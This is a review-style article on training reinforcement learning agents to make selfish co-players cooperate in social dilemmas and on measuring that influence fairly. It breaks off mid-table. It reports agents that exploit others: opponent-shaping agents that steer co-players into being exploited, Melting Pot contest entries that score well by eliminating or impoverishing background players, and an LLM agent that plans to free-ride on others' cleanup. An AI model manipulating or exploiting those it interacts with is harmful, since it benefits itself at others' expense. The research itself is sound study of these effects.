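# Training reinforcement learning agents to encourage prosocial behaviour in others

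## The aim: changing how others behave

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Most research studies how well an agent can do a task itself. A smaller line of work studies agents that lead the programs or people around them to behave more prosocially. *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents* (Paiva, Santos and Santos, 2018) sets out this aim for societies of humans and machines. It describes prosocial behaviour as actions that benefit others but require some sacrifice, such as helping, giving to charity or sharing information.

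In games, researchers have trained agents that turn selfish co-players into cooperators, using several quite different methods. But the same methods also work for exploiting those co-players.

Training an agent to influence others succeeds only if its co-players act more prosocially because it is there. The co-players may be people or agents that belong to somebody else, so the designer cannot reprogram them, and they go on pursuing their own interests. Teaching the agent to cooperate is not much help in this situation, because it changes only the agent's own conduct, and the agent may simply lose out to a selfish partner. Training a whole team on one shared reward is not much help either, because the designer must control every member. Members of such a team have no conflict of interest, since they all receive the same score. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and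 colleagues, 2023) treats these teams as a separate branch of the field, where much of the difficulty lies in working out whose action earned the score.

### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, usually by giving each available action a probability. After each action, the environment returns a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over a game, with later rewards usually counted for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35. As Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with γ = 0 maximises only its next reward, and agents give more weight to later rewards as γ approaches 1.

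Nobody tells the agent which action was right. In the policy-gradient methods common in this literature, the agent plays some games with its current policy, and the algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the return typical of that situation. It then nudges the policy's parameters (adjustable numbers, often the weights of a neural network) so that actions with better-than-typical returns become slightly more probable and worse ones slightly less. Then the agent plays again, many thousands of times over. For player 1 in a two-player game, the update is

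θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂), with the gradient ∇ taken over θ₁ only.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' parameters, V₁ is player 1's expected return, δ is the step size, and the gradient is the direction in which a small change to θ₁ raises V₁ fastest. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call an agent that follows this rule a naive learner. Player 1's return also depends on θ₂, but the rule treats θ₂ as fixed, even though player 2 is adjusting it by the same rule, partly in response to what player 1 does.

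### The games

Nearly all the experiments use social dilemmas, situations in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* gives the usual story, in which two suspects in separate cells can each stay silent or testify. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both testify, they serve two years each. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. Researchers replace the prison sentences with points. In the version below, the player's own payoff comes first.

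| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

With the payoffs in the table, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and gives the other player 3, whatever the other does. Cooperation in this game is therefore prosocial in the plainest sense.

In the repeated game, the same two players can react to each other's earlier moves, which changes the best way to play. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against this player, always cooperating earns 3 every round, for a return of 3/(1 − γ), while always defecting earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a return of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating gives the higher return whenever γ exceeds one third. A selfish player who gives even modest weight to the future should therefore cooperate with a partner who reciprocates,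 and much of the hope for influencing selfish learners rests on this result.

The Stag Hunt poses a milder problem. In one version from *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), players who hunt a stag together get 2 points each, a player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts alone gets less than 1. Nobody gains by abandoning a partner who hunts, but a player may doubt that the partner will hunt. If a lone hunter gets 0, hunting is the better choice when the partner's chance of hunting exceeds one half; if a lone hunter loses 2 points, the chance must exceed three quarters. Both hunting and both foraging are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing its choice alone, and learners that start with too much doubt end up foraging. An influencing agent only has to raise its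 co-player's confidence above the threshold, after which self-interest keeps the co-player hunting.

In most real dilemmas, cooperating takes skill and happens over time, and the harm from selfishness comes later. A choice between two buttons leaves this out, so researchers also use small video games played on a grid. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses the two that have become standard, each with five players who earn 1 point per apple.

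In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a separate body of water. Waste builds up in the water and slows their growth, and above a certain level no apples grow. Each game starts just past that level, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the water before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns no reward, and anyone in the field can collect the apples that grow as a result, so clean water is a public good.

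In Harvest, the players instead share a stock of apples, which grow back faster when more unpicked apples surround them. A patch that the players strip bare never recovers. Each player gains most in the short run by picking as fast as possible, but the group does best if its members hold back.

Hughes and colleagues checked that these games are dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate or to defect and comparing what each kind earned. In Cleanup, for instance, they created free-riders by taking away some agents' ability to clean. To pass the test, agents must earn more when all cooperate than when all defect, but must still have a reason to defect, either because defectors do better among cooperators (greed) or because lone cooperators do worse than defectors (fear). Both games passed, and both remain hard. *OpenSocialJax*, an October 2026 benchmark that includes new versions of both,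 reports that no current frontier model fully resolves either one. One agent reasoned that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

### Why two naive learners end up defecting

Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. From the table, player 1's expected payoff in a single round works out as

V₁ = 1 − p + 3q.

Defecting earns 4 points rather than 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the co-player defects. The gain is 1 point either way, so the coefficient of p is −1 regardless of q. Player 1's update rule adjusts only p, so each update lowers player 1's chance of cooperating on average. Player 2's updates do the same to q. Both probabilities fall towards 0, and the players settle at 1 point each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating.

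The loss comes from the term 3q. Player 1 stands to gain three times as much from the other player's cooperation as it saves by withholding its own, but a naive learner's update ignores how its behaviour might change q. An influencing agent is, in effect, one whose training takes this influence into account.

Learners usually still defect when the game is repeated, even though repetition makes reciprocity possible. Foerster and colleagues trained naive learners on the infinitely repeated game with exact gradients, which ruled out sampling noise as the cause, and found that randomly initialised agents still learned to defect with high probability. A plausible reason is that a random co-player does not consistently repay cooperation. Early in training, defection therefore still earns more, as it does in a single round, and by the time reciprocity could have been worthwhile, the agents rarely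 cooperate. In Cleanup and Harvest, the delay between an act and its consequences makes cooperation even harder to learn, and the standard learners that Hughes and colleagues trained did badly in both.

Learners in this set-up tend strongly to defect, but they don't always. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps when two learners reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection, depending on the learning rate and the discount factor. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested learners come to cooperate, provided they value the future enough compared with the immediate temptation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) obtained cooperation from ordinary training by pairing agents that could adapt within a single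 game with a diverse range of co-players. Experimenters who want to credit an influencing agent with a partner's cooperation therefore need to know what the partner would have learned without the influencing agent.

### Cooperating, influencing and exploiting

An agent can cooperate without getting its co-player to do the same, as experiments with exactly the payoffs above show. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) first paired two learners trained by PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Both ended up defecting, for a total of 2 points per round out of a possible 6. They then paired a PPO learner with an agent trained to favour its co-player's gains alongside its own, whatever happened. That agent averaged 0.7 points per round and the PPO learner 3.7. Under the payoff formula, these averages imply that the agent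 cooperated almost always and the PPO learner in about one round in five.

So the agent cooperated very well but had little influence on its co-player. The pair's total rose from 2 to 4.4, but mostly through the agent's own sacrifices, so a rising group total is poor evidence that anybody else has changed. When Morri and colleagues let the agent switch to a hostile policy for a while after the co-player's moves had harmed it too much, the total rose to 5.99, which is nearly unbroken mutual cooperation. The PPO learner was still maximising its own return, but it now did so by cooperating.

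Getting the co-player to cooperate is not enough either. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used a small language model for each player. Two naive learners drifted into mutual defection here too, at 1.00 point each. The researchers then replaced one of them with a shaper, an agent whose training spans several of the co-player's learning updates and so accounts for where those updates lead. A shaper trained to maximise its own points averaged 3.96 per round and left its co-player 0.10. These payoffs are possible only if the co-player cooperates nearly every round while the shaper defects. Judged by its actions alone, the co-player had become extremely prosocial, repeatedly giving up points for another's benefit, but it would have earned ten times as much by defecting.

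Garcia Segura and colleagues also ran the method with only one change, raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until that was its best outcome. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation, and the co-player averaged 2.86. The reward the designers chose therefore determined whether the shaper cooperated with its co-player or exploited it. The aim has to specify who gains from the new behaviour as well as how much of it there is.

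### Four means of influence

An agent can influence others through its own behaviour, cooperating with those who cooperate and holding back from those who do not, as the imitating agents in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) do. It can also reward or penalise co-players with points beyond those the game gives. The players do this in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, while an agent outside the game does it in Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). An agent can also steer how co-players learn, as in the method of Foerster and colleagues, by choosing moves for their effect on the next learning update as well as on the current round. Finally, a planner outside the game can set the terms on which a group interacts, such as who is linked to whom and what share of the proceeds each member receives.

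## Deciding in advance what will count as success

An experimenter who puts an influencing agent into a group can measure many things afterwards, and at least one of them will probably have improved. Total reward may have risen while most members got poorer, or cooperation may have risen only because the newcomer cooperates. Choosing the comparisons and measures before training begins removes the temptation to report whichever looks best. Six tests cover the main ways to be misled:

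1. Compare the group with the same group without the agent, because cooperation may rise for other reasons.
2. Measure the others' behaviour apart from the agent's own. A group average credits them with what the agent did.
3. Measure the others' returns and how the group shares its earnings. Exploitation can otherwise look like encouragement.
4. Use co-players that the agent did not meet in training, since it may have learned only the habits of its training partners.
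5. Train a fresh selfish agent against the finished one. An agent that has met only cooperative partners may be easy to exploit.
6. Remove the agent and see whether the change lasts, or cooperation that depends on its presence may pass for a permanent change.

### The group without the agent

Comparing behaviour before and after an influencing agent is introduced can mislead, because learners change a good deal on their own. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained selfish learners on an early version of Harvest with no influencing agent. The group's takings started high, because the agents wandered at random and left plenty of apples to regrow. After about 900 games the agents picked so well that they stripped the patches, and their takings fell to less than half the starting level. Takings recovered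 from about game 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above where they had started. An experimenter who introduced an influencing agent at game 1,500 could have credited it with the whole recovery. A control group trained for just as long without the influencing agent would have shown the same rise.

The recovery came about because the agents learned to fire a beam that took another agent out of the game for 25 steps, which left fewer of them picking at any moment. Group size alone therefore affects how long the apples last, so the control group should have an ordinary selfish learner in place of the influencing agent, rather than one fewer agent. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) made this kind of comparison in *The Imitation Game*, between groups that contained their influencing agents and all-selfish groups in the same games.

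### Whose behaviour changed

Suppose three players each cooperate 40% of the time, and an agent that always cooperates joins them. The group's rate of cooperation rises to (1 + 3 × 0.4)/4, or 55%, even though the original players behave as they did before. The number to report is the rate for those three players, which is still 40%. The distortion is largest in small groups, which most experiments use. With 99 original players instead of three, the group's rate would be 40.6%.

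Grid games have no single action for cooperating, so the experimenter also has to decide which acts count as cooperation. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) measured how much pollution each player removed in Cleanup. In HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate clumps of apples, they scored how far each player held back from eating the last apple in a clump. Both measures score each player separately, so the experimenter can easily leave out the influencing agent's own cooperation.

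### What the others earn, and who gets it

Four players who earn 12, 4, 4 and 4 have the same total as four who earn 6 each. The Gini coefficient separates the two cases. It adds up the differences between every pair of players and scales the result by total earnings:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is player i's return and N is the number of players. In the unequal group, the top earner gets 8 points more than each of the other three. The differences add up to 48 when each pair is counted in both directions, and dividing by 2 × 4 × 24 gives 0.25. In the equal group every difference is zero, so the coefficient is zero.

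If the influencing agent is the one earning 12, it should be included when measuring equality, even though it was right to leave it out when counting cooperation. The other three earn 4 each, so leaving it out gives a Gini coefficient of 0 and hides the inequality. The experimenter needs to compare the others' returns with those in the control group, and also measure how earnings are divided among all four agents.

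Perolat and colleagues defined three such measures, which later researchers have kept using. Efficiency is the group's total reward per time step. Equality is 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient of the players' rewards. Sustainability is the average time at which players collect their rewards, so a group that picks all the apples early gets a low score. Because sustainability depends only on timing, a group that picks a handful of apples late in the game scores higher than one that picks hundreds at a steady pace.

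The measures often give conflicting results. McKee and colleagues trained groups of agents with an intrinsic reward for reaching a chosen split between their own earnings and other players'. In some groups, all agents preferred the same split, and in others their preferences varied. The results for four of the groups in HarvestPatch are below.

| Preference | Total return | Equality |
|---|---|---|
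| All selfish | 587.6 | 0.90 |
| All want an equal split | 665.9 | 0.97 |
| Mixed, strongly favouring others on average | 1167.9 | 0.76 |
| All want everything to go to others | 1552.7 | 0.29 |

The pure altruists had easily the highest total return but the lowest equality. Most of them left the apples to others, and a few specialised in collecting. McKee and colleagues suggested also reporting the median return, which falls when a few members take nearly everything. In the four-player example, the median is 4 for the unequal group and 6 for the equal one.

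Sustainability can also rise for an undesirable reason. In the experiment by Perolat and colleagues, it rose during the recovery while peace, their measure of how rarely agents knock each other out of the game, kept falling. When they gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, that agent kept the others out of a territory and harvested there sustainably, while the rest of the map was depleted.

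Researchers now apply similar measures to groups of language models. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) also measures how long a shared resource lasts and how often agents take more than it can sustain. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies groups with one dominant member and also tracks the fraction of the remaining resource that this member takes each round.

### Melting Pot: testing agents among strangers

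An agent can do well on all of these measures with its training partners and fail with anyone else. DeepMind's Melting Pot, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), is the best-known attempt to test for this. It separates each game's map and rules, called the substrate, from a background population of ready-made players. Researchers can train their own agents, the focal population, on the substrate as much as they like, but the agents meet the background players only in the test and cannot learn during it. Since the agents already know the map, a low score after good training results suggests that they have trouble with unfamiliar players.

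The designers made the background players by training bots with special rewards for particular behaviours, then linking the behaviours with simple rules. One Cleanup bot, for example, cleans only if other players are cleaning. The tests come in three modes:

- In visitor mode, background players are the majority, and a newcomer may have to notice and follow their conventions.
- In resident mode, focal agents are the majority, and their cooperation has to survive a few strangers.
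- In universalisation mode, copies of one focal agent fill every seat. An agent that eats while relying on others to clean will do badly.

The 2021 release of Melting Pot had more than 80 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) has over 250, on more than 50 substrates, and allows players with different roles. Researchers can use the games without running the test scenarios, however. *CoDreamer* (2024) reports results on four Melting Pot games but leaves out the scenarios with unfamiliar players.

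The main score is the average return of the focal agents, excluding background players. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the total return of all players would not work as a score across the whole suite, because it is always zero in purely competitive games. But the focal return is the wrong measure of influence, because focal agents can raise it either by cooperating with the background players or by exploiting them.

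Leibo and colleagues therefore also measured the background players' returns and how equal those returns were. Compared with selfish agents, agents trained on the group's average reward generally had lower main scores but on average raised the background players' returns. In Chicken, a game where both players do worst if neither gives way, the group-reward agents raised these returns a great deal but made them slightly less equal, probably because not every background player found a generous partner.

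The background players' returns are only indirect evidence of influence, since these bots also earn more when a focal agent gives way to them. To show influence, an experimenter would have to measure the bots' behaviour, for instance whether the conditional cleaner cleans more. The bots can react within a game but no longer learn, so experiments with them cannot show how an agent affects other agents' learning.

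The scale of the scores can also mislead. Melting Pot scales each result between the score of the worst agent, usually one that moves at random, and that of the best. In Coins, a two-player dilemma, the random agent did so badly that all the trained agents appeared strong. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the trained agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

### What the contests found

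Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe a 2023 contest in which teams that did well on the main score often left the background players with poor returns. In one recorded game, two focal agents eliminated the only background player and then shared the territory. The final had 23 teams and used 51 unseen scenarios across four games. Eight teams beat the best existing baseline, and the winning entry used hand-written rules for each game, including a way of telling its own copies from background players. The organisers concluded that using several measures of welfare, instead of one, would have better discouraged teams from scoring well at the background players' expense.

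Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results by estimating each entry's abilities from its scores in scenarios that did or did not require them. The higher-scoring entries had their clearest advantage in scenarios that required no prosocial ability, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. These estimates are rough because only a few scenarios tested some of the abilities, but they fit what the organisers saw in the recordings.

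The successor contest in 2024 moved to language models and situations described in text, such as organising a strike or negotiating an alliance between villages. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. Agents did worse where a situation called for persuasion or for discouraging antisocial behaviour, which are the skills an influencing agent needs most. All the entries ran on one small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. Several participants also said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which is a sign of overfitting.

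Their protocol scores an entry by the share of players who cooperate, which comes closer to measuring influence than Melting Pot's main score does. But that share includes the entry itself, so it has the same problem as the 55%.

### Trying to exploit the agent

To look for weaknesses, the experimenter freezes the trained agent and trains a newcomer against it, rewarding the newcomer only for its own return. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a newcomer that values future rewards enough should learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat but to defect against an agent that always cooperates.

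Training results can hide an agent's vulnerability to defectors. In two of the Melting Pot games, including a Stag Hunt, Leibo and colleagues found that some agents trained on shared reward did about as well as selfish agents in training but much worse in the tests, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors exploited them.

A failed attempt at exploitation is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the newcomer may just be a poor learner. The Melting Pot paper trained "exploiters" directly on the test scenarios to estimate the highest achievable score. In a repeated game based on rock, paper, scissors, exploiters trained with one algorithm did no better than random play, but those trained with another did very well against the same bots. An experimenter should try several algorithms before calling an agent hard to exploit.

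### Taking the agent away

What should happen after the agent leaves depends on the game. In a Stag Hunt, self-interest should keep the remaining players hunting stag. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish co-player that cooperated only because the agent reciprocated should go back to defecting when it meets a player who doesn't reciprocate. The agent may still have been useful in that case, but only while it was present. It makes sense to run the test once with the co-players' learning switched off, to see their immediate behaviour, and once with it on, to see what behaviour they settle into.

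In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) study how groups withstand disruptions. Their method could serve here, with an agent's departure treated as the disruption. They compare consumption, remaining apples, the Gini coefficient and the delay between meals with the same measures in an undisturbed group, during both decline and recovery. They then combine the scores with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the worst, so three good results cannot easily offset a collapse in the fourth. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have a harmonic mean of 0.57, compared with an ordinary average of 0.81.

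### Why a changed action does not show a changed motive

All six tests measure what co-players do and earn, so they don't directly show what co-players want. In the experiments by Eccles and colleagues, the influencing agents matched how prosocially a selfish learner behaved, and the learner came to act more prosocially. It was still rewarded only for its own gain, but different actions now benefited it.

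A selfish agent and one with an intrinsic reward for its partner's gains might behave identically. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change the incentives, for example by pairing each with a player that always cooperates. Given time to learn, the selfish agent should start defecting, while one that cares enough about its partner's gains should keep cooperating. The designer can also look up how an agent is rewarded. This isn't possible with people, so when someone is generous to a partner who always repays them, it may be unclear whether they are being kind or acting out of self-interest.

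## Influence through the agent's own conduct

An agent that reciprocates can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish learner through its moves in the game alone, and ordinary training should then lead that learner to cooperate. The agent does not need the power to hand out payments or any knowledge of how the others learn.

Agents trained only on the game's payoff rarely learn to encourage prosocial behaviour through their own conduct. Most researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward to the influencing agent's payoff and change nothing else, so the co-players still learn from their own payoffs. They disagree about what the extra reward should be for. The main candidates are the co-player's gains, reciprocity, fairness and influence itself, and agents trained with these rewards act very differently once a co-player defects.

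### Caring about the partner's payoff

Peysakhovich and Lerer tried the simplest option. Their prosocial agent maximises a weighted sum of its own payoff and its partner's:

U = (1 − α) · own payoff + α · partner's payoff

At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 0.5 it values both payoffs equally.

Take a Stag Hunt in which two players who hunt stag together get 4 points each, a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 0. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. A selfish agent expects 4p from stag and 3 from hare, so it hunts stag only if p exceeds 0.75. For an agent that values both payoffs equally, hunting stag together is worth 4, hunting hare together is worth 3, and a mismatch is worth 1.5 whichever of them is left alone with the stag. It prefers stag when

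4p + 1.5(1 − p) > 1.5p + 3(1 − p),

which holds when p exceeds 0.375. For any α, the threshold in this game is 0.75(1 − α).

A lower threshold in one player can change what the other learns. Suppose each player initially expects the other to hunt stag with probability 0.65, and after each round moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards 1 if the other hunted stag, or towards 0 if it hunted hare. Two selfish players would both hunt hare, and their estimates would fall. If one player values both payoffs equally, it hunts stag from the start. After four rounds, its selfish partner's estimate has risen above 0.75, while the prosocial player's estimate has fallen only to 0.43, so both hunt stag from then on. But if both estimates start at 0.5, the prosocial player switches to hare after three rounds, before its partner starts hunting stag.

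Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's α widens the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. If just one player's α is high enough, joint hunting becomes the only stable outcome that the players can reach from uncertain beliefs. In the example above, this requires α = 1, which means the agent ignores its own payoff. They mostly avoid values above 0.5, because an agent with a higher α may give up more than its partner gains. At the values they recommend, a single prosocial agent may therefore only improve the odds of joint hunting.

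In experiments with two policy-gradient learners, making one prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed a good outcome. With five players, the result depended on who was connected to whom. A prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network, where everyone else plays only with the centre, greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt stag. In a fully connected group, one prosocial agent had little effect. In another game, where the player who makes the least effort determines how well a joint project does, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

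They found a similar split in small grid games. In one, a player gets 1 point for picking a young plant, but both get 2 if either waits and picks it when it is mature. (The game is called Harvest, but it is not the five-player Harvest described earlier.) One prosocial agent helped here, because once it waited, its partner easily learned to wait as well. It helped little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearest player. During early random play, the two players seldom step on the stag together, so the prosocial agent mostly gets hurt and learns to avoid the stag.

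The method fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used so far, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 3. In a single round, an agent therefore prefers to cooperate if α is above one quarter and to defect if α is below it, whatever its partner does. If the agent always cooperates, the partner earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and a selfish learner will discover this, as the PPO learner did in the experiment by Morri and colleagues. Encouragement can be enough in a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma the partner has to lose something by defecting.

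### Making defection costly

Tit-for-tat imposes this penalty. A player who defects against it once and then goes back to cooperating gets 4 points instead of 3 in that round, but 0 instead of 3 in the next, when tit-for-tat returns the defection. The immediate gain of 1 point outweighs the later loss of 3 only if the next round counts less than a third as much as the current one. This is the same threshold as for a player who always defects, calculated earlier.

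Copying the last move is easy when the moves are labelled "cooperate" and "defect". In a game like Cleanup, an agent first has to work out how helpful its co-player has been, and then find a way to be about as helpful itself. Eccles and colleagues trained agents to do both in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They call the influencing agents imitators and the selfish learner an innovator. Each imitator receives an intrinsic reward of

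−(N(imitator) − N(innovator))²

on top of its game payoff, where N measures how nice a player's recent behaviour has been to others. If N counted recent acts of cleaning, and the innovator had cleaned six times and the imitator twice, the penalty would be 16. It would fall to 1 if the imitator had cleaned five times. Older acts count for less, so imitators eventually "forgive" bad behaviour.

In one version, the researchers wrote N by hand for each game. In Cleanup, for example, it counted the waste removed, and in Harvest it scored each apple picked by how many others remained nearby. In the other, a "niceness network" learned the measure from experience. The network estimates the imitator's expected return twice, first from the innovator's current situation alone and then with the innovator's chosen action included. The action's niceness is the second estimate minus the first. Cleaning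 should score above zero, because it leaves the imitator better off than the innovator's typical behaviour would.

Both kinds of imitator improved outcomes in all three games tested. In Coins, a two-player game, a player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. Selfish learners left more of the other player's coins alone when partnered with an imitator. In Cleanup, a group of one selfish learner and four imitators cleaned and earned far more than a group of five selfish learners. In a typical recorded game, the selfish learner went to clean from time to time and several imitators followed. In Harvest, selfish groups picked their apples on average a tenth of the way through the game, whereas perfectly even picking would put the average at halfway. Groups with imitators also overpicked at first but later recovered.

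Two further experiments in Cleanup help explain the result. In the first, training the imitators only to copy the selfish learner's policy, with no reward for matching its niceness, worked no better than using selfish agents. This makes sense because copying that happens slowly over many games gives the selfish learner no feedback within a game. In the second, copies of a selfish learner that had become cooperative played with each other and continued learning without imitators. Cleaning and group earnings soon fell, so the cooperation had depended on the imitators.

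The imitators also have practical limits. Four of the five players in Cleanup and Harvest were imitators, so these experiments do not show what a single imitator could achieve among four selfish learners. The niceness network is trained on the innovator's actions but also used to evaluate the imitator's own, so it works only if both players have the same abilities and payoffs. It also requires access to the innovator's situation and actions. In Coins, the imitators did not match approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an earlier method that achieves near-perfect cooperation by switching between a cooperative and a defecting policy trained in advance. The researchers think a selfish partner learns more easily from this method's sharp response to defection. But the method is hard to use in Cleanup, where the best group has some members cleaning and others eating, so there is no single cooperative policy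 to switch to.

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, designed an agent that keeps a running account instead. Their "Reciprocator" estimates how much each of the co-player's actions raised or lowered its own expected return, compared with what the co-player usually does. It adds this to a balance, then subtracts its own effect on the co-player's return. Its intrinsic reward at each step is

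balance so far × the Reciprocator's current effect on the co-player.

Suppose the co-player's last action was worth 2 points to the Reciprocator, so the balance is +2. If the Reciprocator now helps the co-player by 1 point, it earns an intrinsic reward of 2 and the balance falls to 1. If the balance were −2, it would earn the same reward by hurting the co-player by 1 point. Because the Reciprocator's own effect on the co-player is subtracted from the balance, it should stop rewarding or punishing once the balance reaches zero.

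Zhou and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma scored in penalties, where steady mutual cooperation scores about −1 and mutual defection about −2. A naive learner scored −1.98 against another naive learner but −1.06 against a Reciprocator, which scored −1.03, so both were cooperating nearly all the time. The Reciprocator was also hard to exploit. A shaper that had practised on thousands of its opponents' training runs scored −0.65 against a naive learner, which scored −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, the shaper scored only −0.98 and the Reciprocator −1.06. In Coins, a naive learner paired with a Reciprocator came to favour coins of its own colour, and both players still collected coins at close to the maximum speed.

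However, when the agents had to learn the Prisoner's Dilemma from sampled games, the Reciprocator's own cooperation rose and fell. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to reliable cooperators becoming predictable. Once a co-player's actions match what the Reciprocator expects, they add nothing to the balance, and the intrinsic reward fades. Guided only by the game's payoff, the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner. The partner then defects more, the intrinsic reward returns, and cooperation recovers until the cycle starts again. The designers also have to choose by hand how heavily to weigh the intrinsic reward, and the Reciprocator must see every action and reward in the game, whereas the imitators don't need to see anyone else's rewards.

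### Fairness and the motive to punish

Reciprocity responds to what a co-player did. Hughes and colleagues, who introduced the five-player versions of Cleanup and Harvest, instead trained agents to respond to what each player earned. They borrowed a formula from behavioural economics, in which an inequity-averse player i in a group of N has the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

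Here rᵢ is the player's own reward, and the sums run over the other players. This α is not the one in Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula. The α term penalises earning less than others, which people might call envy, and the β term penalises earning more, which they might call guilt. In the grid games, players eat apples at different times, so the comparison uses a running total of each player's rewards in which older rewards count for less.

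Guilt mainly changes the agent's own conduct. An agent that has eaten more than the others loses utility until they catch up, which gives it a reason to clean. Envy can change other players' conduct if the game lets players punish one another. In both of these games, players can fine one another by giving up a little of their own reward. A selfish agent has little reason to do so, since it gives up reward while everyone shares the benefit of better behaviour.

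Suppose four players have 4 points each and a free rider has 12. With α = 2, each of the four has a penalty of 2 × 8/4 = 4 and a utility of 0. If one of them pays 1 point to fine the free rider 8, that player has 3 points and everyone else has 4. Its penalty falls to 2 × 4/4 = 2 and its utility rises to 1, even though it has lost a point in the game. The free rider now loses points immediately after taking too much, which is much easier to learn from than a later shortage of apples. Hughes and colleagues found that in Harvest, one agent with this kind of envy among five was enough to improve the group's results.

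Zhou and colleagues object that agents with such prosocial rewards cannot regulate how less generous players behave. This objection is fair for guilt, but an envious agent that can fine others can regulate their behaviour. Such an agent targets anyone who earns more than it does, though, whether by free-riding or by playing well. The fine in the example also destroyed 9 points, so the group gains only if the free rider learns from it. The next section covers agents that learn when to reward and penalise others directly.

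### Rewarding influence itself

Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for influencing a co-player, without counting the co-player's welfare. As Zhou and colleagues describe the method, the reward is larger the more the agent's action shifts the probabilities of what the co-player does next. The shift is measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the co-player's probabilities given the agent's actual action and the average of those probabilities over all the actions the agent might have taken. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

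This reward does not distinguish between making a co-player more cooperative and making it less so. Suppose the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and its co-player cooperates with probability 0.9 after cooperation and 0.1 after defection. The co-player's average probability of cooperating is 0.5, so when the agent cooperates, it raises that probability to 0.9 and earns an influence reward of about 0.37. If the co-player instead cooperates with probability 0.1 after cooperation and 0.9 after defection, the agent's cooperation makes it more likely to defect, but the reward is still 0.37. Zhou and colleagues conclude that rewarding influence has limited use as an incentive for cooperation. A group may still benefit if its members gain from paying attention to each other, but the reward itself does not depend on that benefit.

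The table compares how an agent trained with each reward would tend to respond to a co-player's defection.

| Intrinsic reward for | Response to defection | What the agent must observe |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's payoff (Peysakhovich and Lerer) | None, so it can be exploited | The partner's payoff |
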